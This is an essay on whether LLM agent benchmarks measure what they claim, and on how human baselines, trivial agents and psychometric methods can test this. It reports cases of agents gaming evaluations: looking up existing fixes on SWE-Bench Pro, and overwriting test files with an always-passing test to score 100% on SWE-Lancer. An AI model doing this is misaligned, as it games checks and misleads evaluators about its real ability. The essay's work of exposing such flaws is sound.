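# Human baselines as a test of what LLM agent benchmarks measure

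## What agent benchmarks claim to measure and why people are tested on them

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal by connecting the model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop in which it receives the result of each step before the next. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for such systems in some environment, with a rule for scoring what the agent did. Developers publish the scores as measurements of an ability, such as software engineering or customer service. Separate evidence is needed to show that a score measures that ability, and one way to get some is to have people do the same tasks and compare their results with the agent's.

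### One task from start to score

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most cited agent benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give a typical example from sympy, a mathematics library. Someone had reported a bug and suggested a fix. The maintainers adopted a slightly different fix, which changed five lines of code.

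An agent given such a task starts with the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. The rest of the set-up depends on who runs the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs it, describes four parts. The model is the LLM under test. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. Epoch AI's harness gives the model a command line and file-editing tools, and runs a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. The environment is a bare Linux container, an isolated workspace with no network access. Epoch AI removes the project's later history from it because that history contains the human fix. The grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. A task counts as solved if all the tests pass, both those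 that failed because of the bug and those that passed before. The score is the share of tasks solved.

An agent's benchmark score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another.

Most older AI benchmarks were simpler to grade. On a multiple-choice test, the grader only compares one letter with another. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents leave behind unstructured results, such as edited files or a changed database, which take specially designed methods to check. Those methods can be wrong. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company gave up on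 SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after its own audit estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that final score must come from broken tasks.

### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

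Psychologists faced this problem long before LLM agents existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls the ability or disposition behind a test score a "construct" and defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct.

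Their running example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But a researcher who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations. It might measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher then has to find out whether people who know the students rate the high scorers as tense, whether patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other groups, and whether the scores are unrelated to career aims. No single finding settles the question, but confidence in the anxiety explanation grows as evidence supports it and rules out the alternatives.

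The evidence a benchmark needs depends on what its developer claims. If the claim is only that an agent can fix small, well-described bugs in 12 particular Python projects, the case is close to what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity, where the tasks are a sample of the thing of interest. A developer who says the agent has 72% of some quantity called software engineering ability has postulated a construct, and needs evidence of construct validity.

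The 1955 definition refers to attributes "of people", and it is far from obvious that an LLM agent has attributes in the same sense. Messick's later account, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), applies more easily because it allows scores to describe objects and institutions as well as people. Messick also insists that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself, because a score depends on who is responding and in what setting as well as on the questions. He treats whether that meaning holds across populations as a continuing empirical question. People and LLM agents are very different populations, so we cannot assume that a task that draws on reasoning in one also does so in the other. Psychometricians call the condition that would justify the comparison measurement invariance.

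Messick names two main threats to validity and thinks both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. SWE-bench Verified has this problem if it is read as a test of software engineering. According to Brand and Denain, 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The people who vetted the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than an hour for about 90% of them, and more than four hours for only three tasks. The tasks rarely require designing a new system or working out what a vague request means.

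The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary with something outside the construct. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam's difficult prose makes it partly a reading test, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension exercise.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, and the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it would otherwise have failed.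 On one task, some models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution.

Working within a memory budget is arguably part of engineering. Messick concedes that the boundary of what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious", and here it depends on what the developer said the benchmark was meant to measure. The coding-tool company Cursor found a less contentious example in a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. In many successful runs, the agent had looked up the existing fix, and scores fell once Cursor blocked the ways of finding it.

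### Three uses of a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark's tasks under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report evaluations, requires reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. Reports must also describe the testing conditions, such as the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, evaluators without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

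The most modest use of a human baseline is to show that the tasks can be done. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends asking whether two experts in the field would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a task, and whether they could pass it themselves. If not, the task needs work. An audit of Terminal-Bench found faults that this check can catch, such as a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it when the grader checks only one location. One competent person's success is enough to show that a task is possible, so this use of a baseline doesn't require knowing how well people do on average.

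Testing people on a benchmark gives its scores a scale. A score of 60% means little until one knows whether people get 30% or 95%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools.

Actual baselines are often much smaller. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for a simulated business user, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. The benchmark's own agent scored below the better of the two on most tasks. But both people could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the agent's results, so the benchmark compared a model with people who may have been using it. Human and agent scores correlated strongly across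 tasks, at about 0.81, but because the same model was available on both sides, the correlation can't show that the tasks draw on the same ability in people and agents.

People's results can also be used to test a benchmark's validity, meaning whether it measures what its developers say it does. This is different from using a human baseline to provide a scale. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". That baseline may rank solving times accurately, but it gives no reason to think that solving sudoku quickly is a measure of intelligence. To test that, someone would have to predict which people should do well and which should do badly if the puzzle measured intelligence, and then check (a known-groups test).

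### The 2024 proposal

*Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check of this kind for agents. The survey comes from a field in which researchers build artificial societies of simulated individuals in software and change one condition at a time to see what happens. It proposes using such societies to explain why LLM agents behave as they do. Its five-step evaluation includes choosing a scenario, building the simulated system, designing experiments in it, and analysing causes by comparing runs with and without an intervention. The experiments would test abilities such as gathering resources, exploring unfamiliar surroundings, building structures, dealing with others and surviving.

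The fifth step, verification, checks whether the experiments represent the abilities they are supposed to test. According to the survey, "Human is the best criterion" for this. People would take part in the same experiments, either controlling agents directly or giving them instructions. Researchers would then compare data from these participants with data from LLM agents and infer whether the experiments "appropriately" reflect the agents' abilities. The check is modeled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

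Having people act through the agents has some merit, because they face the same situations with the same available actions, which removes one obvious source of unfair comparison. But Ma and colleagues give the proposal only one paragraph, with no worked case, and omit details it would need to serve as a test. They do not specify how many people should take part, how skilled they should be, or whether to compare scores, sequences of actions or something else. Most importantly, they do not say which pattern of results would count in favour of the evaluation and which against it.

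It is hard to tell by common sense what an experiment's scores measure. If people and agents get similar scores, the experiment may measure an ability they share, or it may be so easy or so noisy that anyone would score about the same. If the agents do much worse, the experiment may have correctly detected that they lack the ability, or something irrelevant may be tripping them up. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem for two tests that should agree but don't. The fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone can't show which.

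The fifth step requires evaluating the experiment, so the Turing test, which evaluates the machine, doesn't help much either. An agent could behave just like a person in an experiment that measures nothing of interest.

Even if people are the best criterion for an agent benchmark, they may not be a good one. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a test of "compulsive rigidity" that researchers check against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sign of the trait than the test was. In such a case, agreement shows only that the test and the psychiatrist pick up something in common. Human performance on an agent benchmark could be a similarly flawed criterion, since it can depend on fatigue or an unfamiliar interface as well as on the ability in question.

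### How common human baselines are

The best count comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review of LLM benchmarks, including agent benchmarks, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers manually checked the 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

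They coded 146 entries (32.4%) as presenting a human baseline and 305 as not presenting one. These add up to 451 entries, slightly more than the number of papers. Two reviewers independently coded a random subset of 46 papers and agreed on this question 80.5% of the time, compared with an average of 68.1% across all questions. Since they still disagreed on about a fifth of the papers, "about a third" is a safer figure than 32.4%.

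Of the papers in the review, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions concern things with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offer any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which include defining the phenomenon, checking for leaked test items and analysing errors, but they don't recommend a human baseline.

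The review's figure of a third probably overstates how many benchmarks have had their validity tested on people, because it counts any paper with a human baseline. A paper that gives one average for scale counts the same as one that makes and checks a prediction. For agent benchmarks, *AppSci-Bench* calls human baselines without AI rare. Baselines are more common among benchmarks for models that take images as well as text, but they are reported in little detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 of these benchmarks and found that 49 report a human baseline, but only one of the 49 states how long people had to answer.

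## How a human comparison can support or undermine a benchmark

People's scores can count for or against a benchmark, depending on who was tested and what their scores are compared with. Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from published faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. It sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability".

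### The two halves of task validity

"If and only if" joins two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The "if" means that a test taker who has the ability will succeed, and the "only if" means that a test taker who succeeds has the ability.

Results from skilled people help show whether a benchmark's tasks can be done. One competent person's success shows that a task is possible, but when competent people keep failing, the task itself is suspect.

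τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, has tasks of this suspect kind. The agent gets a company's rules, tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a customer played by an LLM. The grader compares the final database with the one it expects and, on some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks (HAL is a leaderboard for agents) lists known faults in 24 of the 50. Princeton HAL also publishes a cleaned version, and its page describes the faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others contradict the rules, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the rules forbid it to cancel. A trained airline clerk would fail that task by doing the job properly, so trying the tasks on a few clerks would probably have exposed the problem.

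Zhu and colleagues had given τ-bench full marks for verified answers, solvable tasks and a reference solution. For the first two, they relied on the τ-bench paper's account of its manual checks. The reference solution is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the grader accepts the answer the benchmark's developers had in mind.

Skilled people can't show whether passing a benchmark requires the ability it is meant to measure, because they all have that ability. That requires test takers who lack it, and the simplest is a trivial program. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing, and it passed exactly those tasks, scoring higher on the airline set than an agent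 built on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. A second trivial agent, which printed the whole database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because on a few more tasks the grader only checks for a piece of text that the database contains.

Testing airline clerks would not have revealed this fault. On the 19 airline tasks that call for a refusal, a clerk would pass by reading the rules and refusing, but the program that did nothing also passed. A human score near 100% would have made the benchmark look sound despite the fault.

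Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't repair it, because agents that act can fail the refusal tasks by granting what they should refuse. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists agents with accuracies of 35.6% and 32.0%, below the program that does nothing. You can't tell from the total alone whether such an agent is good at bookings and bad at refusals or the reverse. The τ-bench team built a new task generator for the successor, τ²-bench. According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, every completed task from this generator leaves a measurable change in the simulated environment, so an agent that does nothing should fail.

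Other developers have found similar faults by scoring trivial agents. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes using a metric f as a headline result only if f(agent that does nothing) + ε ≤ f(reference agent) for some ε > 0. The rule came out of a project on moving code from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, where an empty submission had beaten the real agent on every headline metric published so far. One metric, which measured how closely the new code's behaviour matched the old code's, counted two empty outputs as a perfect match, and Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 test units.

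A script that presses random keys catches slightly different faults than a human comparison does. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, tightened two of its measures, dropped one and replaced another after finding that such a script passed all four too easily.

A trivial program can also show that the harness, rather than the model, is performing the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Two frontier models had scored 97.5, and a script with no LLM scored 96.8. The harness was retrying failed requests, fetching every page, removing the duplicates and submitting the result. The grader checked only the form of the submission, not its values,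 so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. A person in the model's place would presumably have scored about 97 too, because the harness would have carried out the same steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model control of these steps and graded the records against the true ones, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between 0 and 0.974. Both changes were necessary. When only the grader was fixed, every model still tied because the harness still controlled the steps.

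Developers report results for trivial agents less often than for humans, even though trivial agents cost almost nothing to run. Six of ten well-known agent benchmarks reported human performance, according to the assessment tables of Zhu and colleagues. Only GAIA reported results for anything like a trivial agent, which was a search engine, and τ-bench reported neither kind of result.

### Experts and novices

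If a program that does nothing fails a benchmark, the tasks require some ability, but that could be basic reading or knowing how to use a file system. Testing novices gives more specific evidence, because they can read, follow instructions and guess sensibly, and lack only the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

A known-groups test compares groups already known to differ in the skill a benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose experienced accountants pass 90% of the tasks in an accounting benchmark and people with no training in accounting pass 85%. The training adds five points, and people can score the other 85 by reading carefully. If the groups are the same size, expertise explains only about 0.6% of the variance in results. The overall pass rate is 87.5%, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.109. Each group's rate differs from the overall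 rate by 0.025, so the variance between groups is 0.025², or 0.000625. If the novices had passed only 20% of the tasks, expertise would explain about half of the variance.

If novices score 85%, an agent that scores 88% may know no more accounting than they do. If novices score 20%, the agent has done something that untrained people can't, although it may not have done it the way accountants do. Testing more people doesn't change this, because a large enough sample would make the five-point gap statistically significant without making it any larger.

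Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the logic with a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church, which its developers checked by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. People go to church for many reasons, so attendance is an imperfect sign of their attitude, but identical scores in the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl also distrust a match that is too close, because they expect the groups to overlap. For example, an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect because it would measure little besides age. Similarly, a benchmark task that every accountant passes and nobody else does may just test whether people know a piece of professional jargon.

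Experts can also outscore novices for reasons other than the skill a benchmark is meant to measure. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an agent that had to analyse a dataset and name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but answered PECAM1 anyway, which matched the answer key. Because PECAM1 is a textbook marker for these cells, a cell biologist would beat a layperson on this question without opening the data, and the known-groups test would seem to support a benchmark meant to measure data analysis. A better comparison would give some biologists the dataset and others only the question. The paper proposes a similar test for agents, in which the evidence is withdrawn or reversed and the agent gets credit only if its answers change accordingly.

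Finding people who lack an ability has also become harder, because a novice who uses a chatbot during the test no longer counts as a novice. A developer who wants a known-groups result therefore has to control which tools participants can use.

### Measurement invariance

A known-groups test shows what a benchmark measures in people. Carrying the result over to agents requires measurement invariance, which is a condition on probabilities:

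P(success on task *i* | ability, human) = P(success on task *i* | ability, agent)

A person and an agent with the same level of the ability being measured must have the same chance of success on every task, whatever that level is. The average scores of people and agents can still differ, since one group may be more able.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against evaluating AI with tests made for people, apply a more general version of this definition, which covers the whole distribution of answers. They consider it a necessary condition for comparing two populations. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct is different in the two groups. They write the score on an item as

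X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

where ξ is the ability or trait, λ*ᵢ* (the "loading") is how strongly the item depends on it, α*ᵢ* is a constant for the item and ε*ᵢ* is noise. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group and test whether they differ. A different α means that the task is easier for one group at every level of ability. A different λ is worse, because success then depends more on the ability in one group than in the other, and the task is a better test for one of them.

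Most attempts to check invariance between people and LLMs have used personality questionnaires, with poor results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three LLMs filled in a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in human answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion as Sühr and colleagues, that either current LLMs don't have personality in the human sense or the questionnaires measure something else in them. These results don't carry over directly to agent tasks, because personality questionnaires have no right answers.

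A score similar to the human average can mean little. Suppose a test taker answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". The scoring reverses the second item, so the answers become 4 and 2, which average 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average trait scores ran from 2.89 to 3.66. A program that gave the same answer to every item would therefore look about as extraverted as the average person.

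Psychometricians call a failure of invariance on a single task differential item functioning, or DIF. It matters for agent benchmarks and is hard to detect because overall scores can hide large differences between people and agents. In a made-up example, half of a test's tasks use a graphical program and the other half require reading very long log files. People pass 80% of the graphical tasks and 40% of the log tasks, while agents pass 40% of the graphical tasks and 80% of the log tasks. Both groups score 60% overall, so a leaderboard would show them as equal.

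To say more, we need a model of how ability and difficulty produce a score. A common one, the Rasch model, makes the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty. (Difficulty here is whatever makes success less likely. Human completion time is another way to measure it.) For simplicity, treat each group as a single test taker. A pass rate of 80% is a log-odds of 1.39, and 40% is −0.41. For people, then, half B is harder than half A by 1.79 units, and for agents it is easier by the same amount. Which group is more able depends on which half we take to be fair:

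| Assumed to be fair | Agents' ability compared with people's | What follows for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | 1.79 lower | Half B favours agents by 3.58 |
| Half B | 1.79 higher | Half A favours people by 3.58 |
| Neither half, but the biases cancel | Equal | A favours people by 1.79, B favours agents by 1.79 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. The scores determine only how much the relative difficulty of the two halves changes between the groups, which is 3.58. *A different view on DIF* (2010) bases its method on this point. It defines DIF only through differences in difficulty between items, sorts items into clusters whose relative difficulties stay the same across groups, and lets each cluster in turn serve as the "anchor", the set of items the analyst treats as fair.

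We need an anchor because we can't tell whether a task is unfair to agents without knowing their ability, and we can estimate their ability only from tasks that are fair. Strobl et al. point out that nobody knows in advance which items are fair, and that an anchor containing unfair items leads to more fair items being wrongly flagged. Some methods start with the whole test, remove the items that look unfair and estimate again, repeating until the list stops changing. This works reasonably well when most items are fair, as may be the case when comparing two groups of schoolchildren. There is no obvious reason to expect that when comparing people with LLM agents, since half the tasks could easily favour one side.

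Testing more people and more agents would make the 80% and 40% scores more precise, but choosing between the rows would still require other evidence. In the example, one could give the agents a text command for every button in the graphical program and run half A again. If they then passed 80% of the tasks, the interface was the obstacle.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) develops this kind of check in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. The paper distinguishes what a system knows (its competence, the internal rules and states that explain an ability) from what it does when prompted to use that knowledge (its performance). The distinction comes from linguistics, where it explains how a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" can still say "I swimmed yesterday".

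Firestone takes the method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without any apparent concern for where they will land, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall or that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers showed them puppet shows, which require no hand control, in which an object rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating object, as if surprised, which revealed knowledge that their poor hand control had hidden. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but perhaps they only lack the right vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their capacity for language.

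Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair", with examples from image recognition. One is to give machines human limits. Some altered images fool a classifier through changes too small for people to see. When researchers altered images to fool classifiers whose input first passed through a model of the human retina, the alterations that worked also misled people who saw the images briefly.

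A human comparison can also give people the machine's limits. Classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles or bagels, seemingly absurd mistakes. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people picked the classifier's label more often than they would have by chance.

The third is to use different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture down to a critical size, at which their accuracy collapses. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and researchers took this for a fundamental difference. But the patches had been selected through experiments on people. When another team selected patches by testing the classifiers instead, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

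For an agent benchmark, the first two recommendations mean giving humans and agents the same time, tools and view of the task, for instance by having the human baseliner work through the agent's command line. The third means letting each use the interface that suits them. These recommendations can conflict, and which to follow depends on what the developer says the score means. If the claim is that an agent can plan a project, trouble with a calendar widget is only a performance constraint, and the evaluator should remove it. But the trouble is part of the result if the developer claims the agent can replace an assistant who uses that calendar every day.

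Firestone argues that a constraint is a hypothesis to test, and that the tests sometimes count against the machine. This is a reply to the objection that a defender of the machine can excuse every failure by naming another constraint. For example, nine image classifiers of the time stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. Human limits could not explain the gap, since people did better, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone accepted this as a real difference.

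### Four possible results

Suppose skilled people and agents take the same benchmark, and each group scores high or low.

**Both score high.** This result naturally suggests that people and agents both have the ability. It also fits a benchmark that anything could pass, like ComtradeBench with its original harness, or one on which people use the ability while agents use a shortcut. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof and would have done well in a comparison with schoolchildren. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading people's expressions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face.

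The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS talk, and describes a milder modern case. Her group gave three reasoning models and a group of people puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one, and asked them to state the rule in words. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models did so about 70% of the time, and otherwise gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident. A stated rule may not be the one the solver used, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how either group solved the puzzles. Changing the task is a stronger check. When Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote letter puzzles to use a scrambled alphabet, people did about as well as before,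 but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

**People score high and agents score low.** The human result makes it unlikely that the tasks are impossible or the grader too strict. The agents may lack the ability, or they may have it but be held back by the interface, a memory limit or an answer format they weren't told about. Firestone's recommendations are mainly for this second case. The comparison also requires both groups to have taken the same version of the test. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had human experts confirm that each task could be done, and it reports human scores. But some of its tasks use live websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had since broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Part of the gap between that agent's score and the old human scores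 would therefore have come from changes to the websites rather than a difference in ability.

**People score low and agents score high.** The agents may be better at the tasks. Or the people may have been poorly chosen, tired, or new to the software. The agents may also have found a way to pass without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. An honest human baseliner wouldn't do that, so a human score below the agent's can't show whether the agent was better or cheated. Someone has to inspect what the agents produced, without marking an agent down just for working in a way no person would, a mistake known as anthropocentric bias.

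When humans and agents both score low, the tasks may be hard but sound, or they may be broken, and the averages look the same either way. A single undisputed success on each task is more informative than a larger sample of failures. If a task has no such success, its answer key is the first thing to check. The highest accuracy that Princeton HAL lists is 58.8% on the original 50 airline tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that remained after it removed the faulty ones.

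## Controlled trials in which people and agents face the same tasks

When a person and an agent take the same benchmark under different conditions, the gap between their scores depends on the conditions as well as on ability. A controlled trial tries to keep the conditions equal, but this is difficult, and most human baselines for agents achieve it only partly.

### Conditions that have to match

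The conditions that matter most are the instructions, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts, whether the test taker has seen the tasks before, and the reward for doing well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates why tools matter with a test of memory for historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. The paper still recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside and its parts may not be separable. It accepts the odd consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, it proposes giving people the same tools.

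For time, *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a minimum, which is that a report must state how long people had. For full credit it must also state how the evaluators motivated people and how long people actually spent on a typical question, since someone who gets eight hours may leave after two. The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen experts get up to eight hours at $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores, and 14 of them rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or better. Real baselines seldom come with this much detail. (Another design measures people's time instead of limiting it, as the research organisation METR does with its baseliners.)

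STREAM warns that unmotivated people can produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The same error makes a commercial agent look better than it is, so the company selling it has little commercial reason to get the best out of its human participants.

Researchers usually use money to motivate participants. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers answer multiple-choice questions, some alone and some with a chatbot. They ran one pilot without incentives on 100 workers and another with incentives on 60, then paid the 650 workers in the main study $5.00 each plus $0.10 per correct answer. They analysed only the main study, so that everyone in the analysis had worked under the same terms. The bonus was meant to make workers want the answer, as someone with a real question would. It also gave them a reason to look the answer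 up, so Chang and colleagues had to guard against the use of outside tools. Difficulty can also reduce effort. In the pilots, most people found the college mathematics questions too hard and accepted the chatbot's first answer, so the main study included fewer of these questions.

The largest inherent differences between people and agents are in how many fresh attempts they can make and in their prior exposure to the task. A person can do a task for the first time only once, while an evaluator can restart an agent with no memory of its last run as often as the budget allows, and could then report the best run. The task, or one very like it, may also have been in the agent's training data, which is hard for anyone outside the developer to check.

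*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a broad sample of adults, which is meant to show how a system ranks against people. A system above the median matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. STREAM calls for specialists instead, because the threshold that matters for chemical and biological risks is expert performance. Either choice can be right, but estimating percentiles requires a large enough sample, and most agent benchmarks don't have one.

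### Small panels with AI assistants

The two people who tried each task in *AppSci-Bench*, the agent-building benchmark, often got very different scores. On the task of turning recorded customer calls into structured records, one person scored 0.45 and the other 0.74, while the benchmark's own agent averaged 0.64. Across all seven tasks, people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54. Two people on the same task differed by 0.17 on average, about four times the gap between people and the agent, so different people could easily have averaged lower than the agent.

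The agent's average in the human comparison is also the mean of three successful builds, whereas the benchmark's main results count a build that doesn't work as zero. The most useful human result is probably the one on gathering requirements, because it suggests where the agents fall short, which the overall averages don't. People got 83% of the relevant requirements by questioning the simulated business user, while the best model got 65%.

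Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SlackBench*, tested three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark. Its 140 tasks ask about research projects whose records are scattered over chat messages, code repositories and documents. The researchers averaged 84.5%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 92%. Most agents scored below 66%, so the result shows that people are better than most agents. The best agent scored 80.25%, which is inside the interval, so the result doesn't show that people are better than that agent.

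The breakdown by type of task is more interesting than the total:

| Type of task | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 91% | 71% |
| Declining questions that have no good answer | 90% | 90% |
| Summarising | 82% | 77% |
| Inferring a situation from long conversations | 75% | 83% |

People scored 20 points higher than the agent on search tasks, and the agent scored 8 points higher on inference tasks, such as working out which team member was leaving the work to others. With three people and only 20 inference tasks, the agent's lead could be noise. If the pattern is real, people and an agent could get equal total scores while having opposite strengths.

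Like the people in AppSci-Bench, the three researchers could use AI tools, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Both baselines therefore measure people with access to AI tools, and ChatBench suggests that such results are a poor guide to how either people or models perform alone. Chang and colleagues used the accuracy of people alone and of the model alone to predict how often people with a chatbot would get each question right, but their predictions correlated with the real figures at only 0.55 to 0.63. Two models that were 25 percentage points apart on their own were less than 10 points apart when people used them.

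An assisted baseline is still the right one for some claims. If a company is deciding whether an agent can do the work of employees who already use AI, the employees should have their usual tools. An assisted baseline can also show whether the person adds anything. The best Claude Code agent on SlackBench scored 73.7%, which is below the bottom of the interval for people who could use Claude Code, so those people were probably contributing something. But an assisted baseline can't serve as a known-groups test, because the assistant may be supplying the ability. It also goes out of date as assistants improve, since the same three researchers would probably score higher with next year's assistant even if they were no better at the job.

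### What ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure

The most thorough attempt at a matched trial was made for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the ability the games are meant to measure "agentic intelligence" and divides it into four parts: exploring, modeling how the surroundings work, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a way to reach it. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and presents its benchmarks as measures of how far AI remains from that standard.

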